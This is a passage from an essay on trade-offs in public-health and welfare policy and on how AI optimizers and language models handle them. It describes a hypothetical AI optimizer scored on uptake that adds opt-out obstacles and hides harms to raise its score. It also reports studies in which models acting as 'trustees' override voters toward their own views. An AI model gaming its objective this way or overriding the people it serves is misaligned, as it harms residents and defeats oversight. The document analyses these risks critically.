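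KFF's *A Look at Recent Changes to State Vaccine Requirements for School Children* reports a poll in which 81% of parents said that public schools should require measles and polio vaccines, with some exceptions.

### Does tightening exemptions work?

From 2016, California abolished religious and personal-belief exemptions from its vaccine requirements. Sindiso Nyathi and colleagues (2019) compared California with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the law. They estimated that measles vaccine coverage rose by 3.3 percentage points more than it would have without the law. Non-medical exemptions fell by 2.4 points, while medical exemptions rose by 0.4, or about one for every six non-medical exemptions lost. This suggests that some parents found doctors willing to grant medical exemptions instead. California had also begun to enforce its limits on admitting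 children who were behind on their vaccines, so the law may not account for all of these changes.

State rankings show a similar pattern. Mississippi and West Virginia once vaccinated about 99% of their kindergartners, but Connecticut, New York and Maine had the highest rates in 2024–25, according to East Idaho News' *States that once led in child vaccination fall as they expand exemptions*.

Along with these gains, some children lose their school places, which vaccination statistics don't show. Smith (2026), in *7K students have left Maine's public school system*, reports that in the five years after Maine ended non-medical exemptions, schools removed 200 students and about 7,000 left the public system. Many of the 7,000 probably left for other reasons, since the period included the pandemic and home schooling grew across the country. But when parents leave over the vaccine rule, their child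 loses a school place because of a decision the child didn't make. The child also remains unvaccinated, and may no longer be counted in the figures for public schools.

### What makes an opt-out real?

An opt-out is real when people know about it and can use it easily and without penalty, which are also the conditions under which silence counts as consent. Since May 2020, the law in England has treated most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have recorded a refusal. Recording one takes a few minutes online and does not affect anyone's medical care, but it is harder to be sure that people know they can do it.

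Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) showed how much the default can matter. They asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. The opt-out result was therefore close to what people chose without a default. But if most people had wanted to refuse, the same tendency to stay with the default would have enrolled people against their wishes. A planner can check for this by requiring a random sample of people to choose with no default and comparing their answers with the enrollment rate under the default.

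A default can also increase enrolment without achieving much else. Adam Arshad, Benjamin Anderson and Adnan Sharif (2019) compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in organ donation after death between those with opt-out and opt-in systems. Under an opt-out system, hospitals still have to identify donors, and doctors usually consult the family.

In 2021 the National Health Service in England planned to collect data from family doctors' records for research and planning, but it notified patients poorly and gave them a few weeks to object. After newspapers and campaigners publicized the plan, more than a million people opted out of data sharing in about a month, and the government postponed it. Many of them had presumably not objected earlier because they didn't know they could. Objecting was also confusing, because there were two separate opt-outs, one online and one through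 the family doctor.

An earlier scheme, care.data, had a more basic fault. The NHS agency responsible admitted in 2015 that it had not acted on the objections of as many as 700,000 patients, even though they had received notice and filled in the form.

No one has to fill in a form for the folic acid in British flour. From December 13, 2026, UK millers must add 250 micrograms of folic acid to every 100 grams of non-wholemeal wheat flour, though the smallest mills are exempt. Folic acid helps prevent neural tube defects such as spina bifida, which develop in the first weeks of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. The government expects to prevent about 200 cases a year, or one for roughly every 340,000 people. As in Rose's paradox, almost everyone who eats the flour will gain nothing from the folic acid.

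Anyone who objects can buy wholemeal or gluten-free bread without explaining themselves to an official. This is much easier than filtering fluoride out of tap water, although fortified flour is harder to avoid in biscuits and restaurant meals. Leaving one common type of flour unfortified reduces the programme's benefit somewhat, but it gives objectors an easy way to opt out of a measure that would otherwise be almost as hard to avoid as fluoridation.

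### When should opting out take effort?

Oregon's counselling rule makes refusal slightly harder to discourage parents who would sign a form only because it is quicker than a trip to the doctor, without stopping those who feel strongly. A similar hurdle could also deter people with weaker reasons for opting out in the town. Suppose that leaving policy A takes an afternoon, which counts as a loss of 0.5. People with a positive test result expect to lose 3.25 under A, so they will still leave. But someone with a 2.5% risk expects to lose only about 0.28, so they will stay in a policy that is bad for them.

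Requiring effort to opt out also screens out people for reasons unrelated to what they have at stake. Giving up an afternoon is harder for someone with two jobs, and completing a complicated form is harder for someone who reads poorly. The best justification for a deliberate obstacle is that refusing endangers other people, as refusing a measles vaccine can. Policy A lacks that justification because nobody else loses anything if the ten leave.

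An optimizer scored on uptake has a reason to add obstacles whether or not they are justified. Suppose the town tells an AI system to run policy A with an opt-out, and its score is the share of residents who take part. With a one-page online form, all 108 people with a positive result leave. The system then tries requiring an interview during working hours, and two-thirds of them give up, including six of the nine victims in the group:

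| Way to leave | Uptake | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One-page online form | 89.2% | 841 |
| Interview in working hours | 96.4% | 607 |

The system's score improves while the town loses 234 units of welfare, and this can happen without anyone intending it. A system that tests thousands of versions of a web page will keep the one where the fewest people opt out, perhaps because the link is hard to find or the deadline is short. Human officials with an uptake target have the same incentive, but they test far fewer versions and might be embarrassed to defend some of them.

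Scoring the system on welfare would remove the incentive in this example if the score counted what happened to the six. It might not for a contagious disease, because each refusal can make other people worse off, so the system could score higher with a form that hardly anyone finishes, even if welfare were measured perfectly. The council could instead set the form itself and forbid the system to change it. It could also ask a random sample of participants whether they knew they could leave and whether they had tried. If it wants refusal to be costly, it can vote openly for a fine, which residents can contest.

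## What is owed to those who lose?

Even if residents can leave policy A by filling in a one-page form, one still loses 50 because the test cleared them by mistake. If A were a measure that nobody can easily leave, like a water additive, all ten would lose. The town could still pay them afterwards.

Restoring the ten to zero takes 500 units. If the 990 winners contribute equally, each gives up about 0.505 and keeps about 0.495, which is still more than the 0.3 they would get under B. The ten would also have had 0.3 each under B. Raising them to that level takes another 3 units and leaves each winner with about 0.492, so A with compensation is better than B for 990 residents and no worse for the other ten.

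Compensation works only if a transfer can make up for the loss and most of the money reaches the people who lost. The winners have 693 units more under A than under B, and the ten who lose need 503, so at least 73% of what the town collects has to reach them. If lawyers, assessors and false claims take more than 27%, the winners would be better off under B.

### The Kaldor–Hicks test

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a policy by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They measured gains and losses in money, which avoided the comparisons of welfare between people that Robbins had rejected. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high. Repeal lowered the price of bread but also reduced landlords' incomes. Kaldor thought economists could show that the country was able to compensate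 the landlords, but he considered whether to do so a political question.

The usual objection is that losers gain nothing from compensation that is possible but never paid. Amartya Sen argued that the test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, because nobody ends up worse off, and unconvincing if they don't, because the ten would take little comfort in knowing that they could have been compensated.

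Defenders of the test reply that governments make many decisions, so people who lose from one policy will gain from others. Suppose the town adopts 100 policies like A, with ten losers chosen at random each time. The average resident gains 49. But about 26% of residents lose at least twice and end up worse off than if the town had done nothing. If the losers came from the same street every time, its residents would never recover their losses.

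### Does payment make the harm permissible?

Paying the ten might make it permissible to adopt a policy that would otherwise wrong them, or the policy might be permissible anyway and still leave them owed compensation.

Joel Feinberg described a debt of the second sort in 1978. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food, and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think he may do this but owes the owner for the damage. The debt doesn't show that he acted wrongly. His ability to pay also doesn't explain why he was permitted to break in, since a penniless hiker would have been permitted to do the same.

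Oral polio vaccine was like this while polio was spreading. The programme prevented far more paralysis than it caused, so it was permissible, and the public owed a great deal to any child the vaccine paralysed. Policy A is different because ten people lose a lot so that others can each gain a little. It is more like breaking into the cabin because your tent is uncomfortable, and paying for the window would not excuse the break-in.

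The philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle, as Endörfer explains it, is that we may impose a risk only if we guarantee the victims enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable extent. The argument is that people can reject a risk when a similar benefit is available at a lower risk. Compensation lowers the risk by making accidents less bad for the people they injure, much as inspecting aeroplanes lowers it by making accidents rarer.

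Endörfer agrees that we need something like this principle, but argues that ex ante contractualists, who judge a policy by each person's prospects, cannot explain why. Jeb, the Amish farmer who lost an arm to falling aeroplane parts, was one of ten million people who each had a one-in-a-million risk of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. The airlines could promise that sum to anyone they injure, or give all ten million people 50 cents now and nothing later. Either way, they should expect to pay $5 million, and each person's prospects improve by 50 cents. So nobody has an ex ante reason to reject the second scheme, although it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already been compensated.

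The town has the same problem if everyone runs the same risk. With compensation, each resident has a 99% chance of gaining 0.495 and a 1% chance of ending at zero, for an expected gain of 0.49. Without compensation, the expected gain is also 0.49.

One reply is that most people dislike risk and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger payment would change their minds. Someone who turned down 50 cents might take $10. That would cost $100 million, or a dollar each if 100 million passengers shared the bill. Contractualists do not add up such small burdens.

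Another reply is that we have a general duty to help people in Jeb's position. If that help is worth as much as the $500,000, it would also satisfy people who judge by outcomes, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage, that it permits air travel. If the duty covers only a trip to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. This argument seems right, though an ex ante contractualist could use the theory only to decide whether planes may fly, and use other principles to decide what we owe people afterwards.

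On the ex post view, compensation can remove the complaint itself. Robert Nozick called compensation full if it leaves a person no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Once Jeb has full compensation, the strongest complaint belongs to the passengers who would lose their flights under a ban. By the same reasoning, the town may adopt A, but only if it pays the ten in full, so the council should set the money aside first. If the town never pays them, it should not have adopted A, whereas a justified polio programme remains justified even if the government never pays an injured child the compensation it owes.

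Even full payment doesn't excuse everything. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger, and pay for any injury. The rule would be wrong however generous the payment. He quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who says compensation should not become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others".

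### Vaccine injury schemes in the United States

In the 1980s, lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the American vaccine market, and in 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. A tax on each dose pays for it. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), claimants file in a federal court and do not have to prove negligence. An official table lists 14 injuries and how soon after vaccination each must begin. If a claimant's injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government shows that something else probably did. Other claimants must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused their injury.

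*Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that helps run the programme, reports that 11,050 of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 and since decided were successful. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses in that period, so there were about two awards per million doses. This is not the rate of injury, because about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury, and some injured people presumably never claim.

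Cases take two to three years on average, and the law allows only eight special masters, the officials who decide them. The $250,000 limits on payments for a death and for pain and suffering have not changed since the programme began. Lack of money does not explain the delays or the unchanged limits. In the 2025 fiscal year, the programme's trust fund earned $169 million in interest, according to KFF, while claimants received $143 million, according to HRSA. Lawyers received another $64 million, partly because the programme usually pays them even when a claim fails, which helps people who could not otherwise afford a lawyer. About 69% of the payments therefore reached claimants. With the same overheads, a scheme for policy A would fall short of the 73% it needs.

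Covid vaccines come under a separate emergency programme with a higher standard of proof. It has no table of Covid injuries, does not pay for lawyers, and allows no appeal to a court. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims, including some about other vaccines and drugs, and found 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Another 6,756 were pending. KFF puts the number of eligible Covid claims at 0.14 per million doses, about a fourteenth of the rate in the ordinary programme. Because the programmes' rules differ so much, the gap is weak evidence about which vaccines are safer.

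Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, said in 2025 that the ordinary programme had become corrupt, but KFF says he gave no evidence. He wants it to cover more conditions, including autism, although no credible evidence shows that vaccines cause it. Paying for such a common condition could bankrupt the programme, and parents might take the payments as proof that vaccines were responsible.

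Other changes could help people with genuine injuries. Kennedy's department planned to propose a table of presumed Covid vaccine injuries in November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. In October it announced a research clinic for vaccine injuries, a better monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

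### The British scheme

The UK's Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme makes a single tax-free payment of £120,000. NHSBSA, the health service body that administers the scheme, sets out two conditions in *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme COVID-19 claim volumes and outcomes*. The vaccine must have caused the disability on the balance of probabilities, and the person must be at least 60% disabled, so someone assessed at 59% gets nothing. NHSBSA says the payment is not compensation, and claimants may still sue.

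Ashley Dalton, then a health minister, told Parliament that the UK's Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme had received 22,079 Covid claims by October 2025 (*Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme*, 2026) and had made 246 awards by the end of that year (*Coronavirus*, 2026). The UK gave about 132 million Covid vaccinations in 2021 alone, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*, so the scheme has made fewer than two awards per million doses. NHSBSA's *FOI 02948* gives an average wait of 277 days from registration to outcome.

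In April 2026 Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, praised the vaccination programme but called for urgent reform of the vaccine compensation scheme. She recommended raising the payment to at least £200,000 and abolishing the 60% threshold (Morning Star, 2026). The government last revised the amount in 2007, so the increase would do little more than offset inflation. In October ministers promised to reform the scheme, according to Cedar News' *Covid vaccine compensation scheme set for overhaul after Inquiry criticism* (2026).

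Abolishing the threshold would not help people who cannot prove that a vaccine injured them. Between April and September 2025, the scheme made 15 Covid awards and rejected 3,419 claims over causation, according to Dalton's *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2025). Many of those claimants may have been ill for other reasons, but a scheme that requires each person to prove causation will also turn away some people whom a vaccine harmed.

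### Harms that nobody can trace

Suppose policy A gives ten residents an illness that ten others would have caught anyway. Doctors cannot tell the two groups apart, so each of the twenty patients has a 50% chance of being a victim of A. That falls short of the "more likely than not" standard, so nobody gets paid, even though A certainly harmed ten people.

Now suppose that only nine people would have fallen ill anyway. Each of the 19 patients has a 53% chance of being a victim, so they all qualify. Paying them 50 each costs 950, which leaves the 990 winners with 40 units between them. The town could avoid this jump by paying in proportion to the probability. With 20 patients, it would pay each of them 25. The total of 500 is the right amount for the town to pay, but each victim would still be 25 short.

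### Deaths, and losses people would not sell

Payment cannot compensate a person who has died, though it may make up for some of what the family lost. About a third of the UK's Covid awards have gone to bereaved claimants, according to figures in NHSBSA's *FOI 03339*. If the ten died under policy A, the winners could not compensate them by giving up 0.505 each.

People accept money for small risks of death. If 10,000 workers each take a 1-in-10,000 risk for an extra $1,000, economists say the workers value a "statistical life" at $10 million. This figure is useful for deciding how much to spend on safety. But none of the workers agreed to die for $10 million, and a worker who dies was paid only $1,000 for taking the risk.

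Compensation cannot remove a complaint about death, so the ex post view usually forbids a policy that we expect to kill someone unless it prevents more deaths or other harms as serious. Endörfer accepts that this might mean keeping flight paths away from homes.

Some people would also refuse any sum for a home their family has lived in for generations, or for permission to give their child a vaccine their religion forbids. If the Kaldor–Hicks test uses the amount they would accept, one such person can block a policy. If it uses the amount they could pay to prevent the loss, their objection counts for no more than they can afford. A family might refuse £1 million for its house but have only £20,000 to pay to keep it. A town that takes the house and pays the market price should not claim to have fully compensated the family.

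### What would an AI-set policy have to record?

Someone injured by a vaccine at least knows that they had an injection, and usually when. A resident harmed by an AI system that adjusts benefits, traffic or clinic appointments every week may not know that anything changed. To find and pay the losers, the town would need a record of:

- which version of the policy applied to each resident, and when
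- what the system predicted for that resident, under the policy and under the alternatives it rejected
- what happened to each resident afterwards, for as long as the harm might take to appear
- what happened to similar people whom the policy did not yet affect
- who applied for compensation, what they received, and why any claim failed

The rejected alternatives matter because "no worse off" depends on what would have happened otherwise. The ten are owed 500 in total if the town would have done nothing, and 503 if it would have chosen B.

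Comparing people under the policy with people outside it is the only way to detect a harm that looks like an ordinary illness. Suppose again that ten residents would fall ill anyway, and the town tries A on a random half of its people. It should expect about ten cases in the half that gets A and five in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. If 100 similar towns did the same and pooled their records, they would expect about 1,000 cases against 500, which would be unmistakable. They still would not know which 500 people A had harmed, but they could publish a table like the American one, so that people with that illness would not have to prove the cause on their own.

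These records would carry the same privacy risks as a forecast of who will be harmed, but victims of a policy can hardly gather the evidence themselves. Hallett's inquiry also wanted regulators to have easier access to health records, according to Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 4 report*.

The department that pays compensation should not control the records of who was harmed, because it saves money whenever a victim goes unnoticed. Likewise, if the optimizer's score includes only recorded losses, it can score higher by choosing policies whose harms are hard to trace.

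## What do AI systems favour when they design or judge policy?

Most research on what AI systems favour has used simulations and small games, where researchers can record every gain and loss. Two early systems, the AI Economist and Democratic AI, learned from scratch to maximize a stated objective. Newer systems use language models, which already have tendencies from their training.

### Taxing a simulated economy

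*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulated four or ten workers who gathered stone and wood, traded them, and built houses for money. Some workers earned much more from a house than others. A planner set the tax rate for each income band every year and shared the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner learned by trial and error. In one version, the planner's score was the workers' average utility, weighted by the inverse of income, so a worker earning 10 coins counted ten times as much as one earning 100. In another, the score was equality multiplied by productivity.

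With four workers, the learned taxes beat a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez by 8% on the first objective and 12% on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. In the four-worker economy, tax rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the bands just below and above that range. The most skilled builder lost the most, transferring 46% more to the other workers than under the comparison taxes.

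A tax on the builder could also hurt the poorest workers. When the rate on high incomes rose, the builder bought less stone and wood, so the two least skilled workers earned less from selling these materials, although they never paid that rate. Saez's formula leaves out such effects, and a real government would also struggle to trace them.

Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not ready for use in real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on the welfare function and on the simulation including all the ways people would respond.

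The second objective would change the town's decision. Suppose everyone starts at the same level and we measure equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If we multiply total welfare by equality, policy A gains 490 points from the higher total but loses about 505 because of the inequality it creates, so it scores about 15 points below doing nothing. Policy B scores 300 points above doing nothing.

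### A rule that people voted for

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used votes as the objective. Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received between two and ten each. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided the proceeds.

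The researchers first trained simulated players to imitate how people played and voted. An AI system then searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes. Finally, new groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival one, and voted for the rule they wanted to use again.

| Rival way of dividing the fund | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
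| In proportion to the coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 54.5% |
| A rule learned from purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The AI's rule resembled the third rival rule, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Free riders therefore lost out, and rich players did too. Suppose one player has ten coins, the three others have two each, and everyone contributes half. The fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8, and the third rival rule gives each player 3.2. Each poorer player put in 1 coin and gains 2.2, while the rich player put in 5 and loses 1.8.

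The rich player has some bargaining power, because withholding contributions leaves less for everyone. When coins were unequal, the rule learned from self-interested simulated players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, and real players with ten coins then stopped contributing. The ten people harmed by policy A have no such power, because the other 990 don't need their cooperation.

A system trained to win votes would choose A, which would beat B by 990 votes to ten. It would still choose A if the ten lost 500 each, even though B would then have the higher plain total. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority", and suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective. They describe the method as a way to develop policy ideas and say it does not support letting AI govern.

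### Language models as policy designers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to simulate both a planner and 100 workers. Each worker had an invented biography that drew on US census data, such as an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. The planner proposed new tax rates in writing, saw how the workers responded, and tried again. Its final rates scored 93% higher on social welfare than US federal rates. Rates found by a step-by-step search through small changes scored 114% higher.

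These gains are hard to interpret because a language model also judged whether each worker was satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfaction lowered the welfare score. The voting experiments are more informative. Nobody had programmed the workers to exploit a minority, but in a group of three, two repeatedly elected each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

Another project searched for good rules of conduct. In Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, six language-model agents collect materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates whichever agent has contributed least. A society's score is half its productivity, plus 0.3 times its survival rate, minus 0.2 times its level of conflict. The researchers had a language model rewrite the society's rules again and again, keeping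 the versions that scored best:

| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0.556 |

The best rules more than doubled the first score, but the number of survivors stayed the same because the simulation always eliminates four of the six agents. A council that saw only the overall score might think the new rules had helped the weakest agents, when nearly all of the improvement came from productivity.

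*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) gives AI a purely advisory role. Members of the public suggested 31 measures against political manipulation with AI, which can be combined in about two billion ways. A language model rewrites a short story about the harm as if a given set of measures were in force. Another model, adjusted to match public ratings, scores how severe and widespread the harm is in the new version. The overall score also includes experts' cost estimates and the public's support for each measure.

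The user decides how much weight each of the three parts gets. With equal weights, the search chose a few cheap and popular measures. When reducing harm had the most weight, it chose many more. Within the harm score, a one-point fall in severity counts nearly twice as much as a one-point fall in how many people are affected, which gives some priority to those who suffer most. The score includes the cost to whoever carries out a measure, but any other harm the measure does would lower the score only if it appeared in the rewritten story or the public had thought of it.

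### Harming some and helping everyone

Utilitarians combine equal concern for everyone with a willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Many people accept only one of these ideas, so the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychological questionnaire from 2018, measures them separately. Respondents rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement on "impartial beneficence" is that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when it could do others a great deal of good. One on "instrumental harm" is that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage to save more lives.

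Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the questionnaire to 15 language models from 2023 and 2024, varying the wording and the order of the options. Some of the average scores were:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
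| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Of the eleven models that gave consistent answers about harm, ten scored below the public's average. Most models scored above the public's average on impartial beneficence, but the larger ones scored closer to that average or below it. The public's averages came from only 282 people, though a survey of more than 15,000 people in Latin America found similar ones.

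A model that answers the question about collateral damage like GPT-4 might still accept policy A, especially if the loss appears only as a number in a spreadsheet. The question is about trading lives for other lives, whereas policy A trades large losses for tiny gains.

Discussion can change a model's answers. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, both alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model that discussed each dilemma over several rounds. When the harm was direct, such as pushing one person to save five, all six models found it more acceptable in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. On average, discussion raised the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 80%. Groups of people shift in the same direction.

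Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch that would kill one person to save many. Adopting policy A is more like this case, since the council never touches the ten. The study is therefore only weak evidence that a committee of AI agents would favour A more than a single agent would. But it suggests that testing one agent is not enough if the council plans to use several.

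### Kidneys, vaccines and fluoride

Later studies examine health policy more directly. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families on a case in which two patients need the same kidney, and one of them may have contributed to their illness by, for example, drinking heavily. The models held that patient responsible for the behaviour about as much as people did, averaging 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.42. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, whereas the models usually chose at random and rated it unfair to decide by past behaviour. Letting the models reason for longer did not bring them closer to people's choices.

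The models also blamed patients who had not known about the health risk much less. This seems reasonable, and it matters for any system that advises on who should bear the cost of a preventable illness. A lottery is one way to be fair to two patients with equal needs. It would not help the town choose between A and B, because the people on each side have very different amounts at stake.

What a model favours can also depend on who is supposed to be deciding. According to *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models put personal autonomy first when a patient makes the decision, the patient's welfare first when a doctor does, and fairness to the group first when a committee does. A model asked about policy A might therefore focus on the right to refuse it if the question came from one of the ten, and on what is fair to the town if it came from the council.

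*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and three other models voted on behalf of 100 invented American voters on policies including vaccine mandates and fluoridation. Each model voted both as a delegate, who votes as the person they represent would, and as a trustee, who votes for what they think is in that person's interests. As trustees, the models estimated how each policy would affect the voter in the short and long term.

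All four models favoured requiring vaccination for public schools and keeping fluoride in the water. As delegates, they predicted that 83% to 100% of voters would support the vaccine requirement and 91% to 100% would support fluoride. As trustees focused on the long term, they cast 89% to 100% of votes for the vaccine requirement and every vote for fluoride. An optimizer that used these simulated residents would find almost no objectors, although many real towns have plenty of them.

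Fulay and colleagues treated school vaccine requirements and water fluoridation as matters of expert consensus. But experts can agree that vaccines work and still disagree about whether schools should turn unvaccinated children away. One of the sources the paper cites on fluoridation, the 2024 Cochrane review, found that the benefit may now be small or zero.

On policies that the researchers considered contested, such as immigration, the trustee role moved votes towards the model's own position. For GPT-4o, agreement with that position rose from 63% of votes to 83%. Across the models, it rose from 19% to 62% for Republican voters and from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, but fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. The voters were fictional and the models are now old, but the results point to a risk that a system told to serve people's long-term interests will mainly override those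 who disagree with it.

### Do answers predict conduct?

The kidney study shows that a model's answer to one question poorly predicts even its answer to the next. Hosseini and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models' stated values differed from their decisions.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions over a longer period by having each of 20 models assign a series of tasks to 12 smaller models of varying ability. Receiving a task counted as a benefit, like being offered work, and the score multiplied equality by the return on the cost of the work. The 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64 for equality, where 1 means equal shares, while random assignment scored 0.82.

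Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, but this is doubtful because the models were not especially efficient either. A simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best results so far achieved a return of 122, while no model got above 70. Another simple rule, which gave each task to whoever had received the fewest, had a better combined score than any model. Some of the most capable models, including GPT-5, relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on how well they did, so some of the inequality may have come from poor judgement.

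The choices were also easy to change. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each decision in a single sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality raised their scores by 0.08 on average.

None of these experiments compared a model's questionnaire answers with its decisions about real people over months, so they cannot show how well the answers predict the decisions. A council could learn more by testing a system on the kind of decision the council makes. It could present policies like A and B hundreds of times, changing the wording, the order and who is supposed to be asking, and count how often the system recommends A and how often it mentions the ten.

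### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under the constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should respect people's right to make their own decisions. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should usually put their autonomy first. When weighing possible harms, Claude should consider whether the only people at risk have consented, a consideration that would count against policy A. Claude should also act, where feasible, in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, and take objectors seriously. This is close to Scanlon's test, but it is one of many aims in the constitution.

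The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells a model not to steer users towards its own agenda, pursue goals beyond those its instructions imply, or act as an enforcer of morality. A model that followed these rules would not start maximizing the town's welfare on its own initiative, but it might do so if the council asked.

Both companies want their models to be even-handed on contested political questions and clear about facts where the evidence is strong. A model that followed either company's rules would answer a question about school vaccine mandates by stating plainly that the measles vaccine works, then giving the main arguments for and against compulsion. This is quite different from voting on someone's behalf, as the models did in the study by Fulay and colleagues.

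The rules on autonomy are clearest when a person asks about their own life. When a council asks for the best policy, the ten people who most need protection are not part of the conversation. Under both documents, models should consider harm to third parties, but neither document specifies how large a loss to ten people must be to outweigh a small gain for 990.

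## How can an optimizer be made to protect those who lose?

A council can write a limit into the objective before the search begins, rather than rely on the model to judge when a large loss to ten people outweighs small gains for 990. One such limit is a welfare floor, a level below which the optimizer may not push any person's or group's welfare, whatever the gain to others. Alternatively, the council can let groups of residents veto options and have the optimizer choose from the rest. This protection depends on how many people object, whereas a floor depends on how much somebody would lose.

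### Maximizing welfare above a floor

Wojtowicz and colleagues, who consider only weighted sums because of Harsanyi's theorem, give each person n a floor bₙ. The optimizer then has to

maximize Σ wₙUₙ, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n,

where Uₙ is the person's welfare and wₙ their weight. Suppose the town sets every floor at zero, measured from doing nothing. Policy A puts ten residents at −50, so the optimizer has to reject it and choose B. The total falls from 490 to 300, which means that protecting the ten costs the town 190 units.

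The floor works like extra weight for the people it protects. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best policy that respects the floor also maximizes Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ, where ηₙ is an addition to the person's weight and is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor. In the town, each of the ten needs an addition of 0.38, which brings their weight to 1.38 and makes the weighted sum for B equal to that for A.

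The town could get the same result by fixing the ten's weight at 1.4, but only for this particular choice. Suppose 990 newcomers arrive who would also gain 1 each under A and 0.3 under B. The ten would then need a weight of 2.76, so 1.4 would no longer protect them. A floor raises their weight as much as necessary. A floor should therefore appeal to anyone who thinks small gains can never add up to outweigh a great loss. But it also means the town would reject A however many people it helped, and that lowering the floor from −49 to −50 would allow A.

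A floor can reduce the total by less if the optimizer may also transfer money. A system that maximizes the plain sum won't make the winners compensate the ten, because compensation leaves A's total at 490. Under a floor of zero, it can choose A only if the ten are fully compensated, and A with compensation still beats B. Protecting the ten then reduces the total by what the payments cost to administer, instead of by 190.

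Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer rule, "public spirit", under which people accept a loss if society gains enough from it. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much each person cares about the average resident's welfare as opposed to their own. If γ is 0, nobody may lose anything. Policy A raises average welfare by 0.49 and lowers the welfare of each of the ten by 50, so it passes only if γ is above about 0.99, which is more public spirit than almost anyone has.

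### Floors on averages and floors on outcomes

The floors in this work apply to a person's average welfare over many decisions, including decisions the system makes at random. An optimizer that could use a lottery would therefore choose A with a 0.6% chance and B otherwise, which gives each of the ten an expected welfare of zero and raises the expected total to 301.

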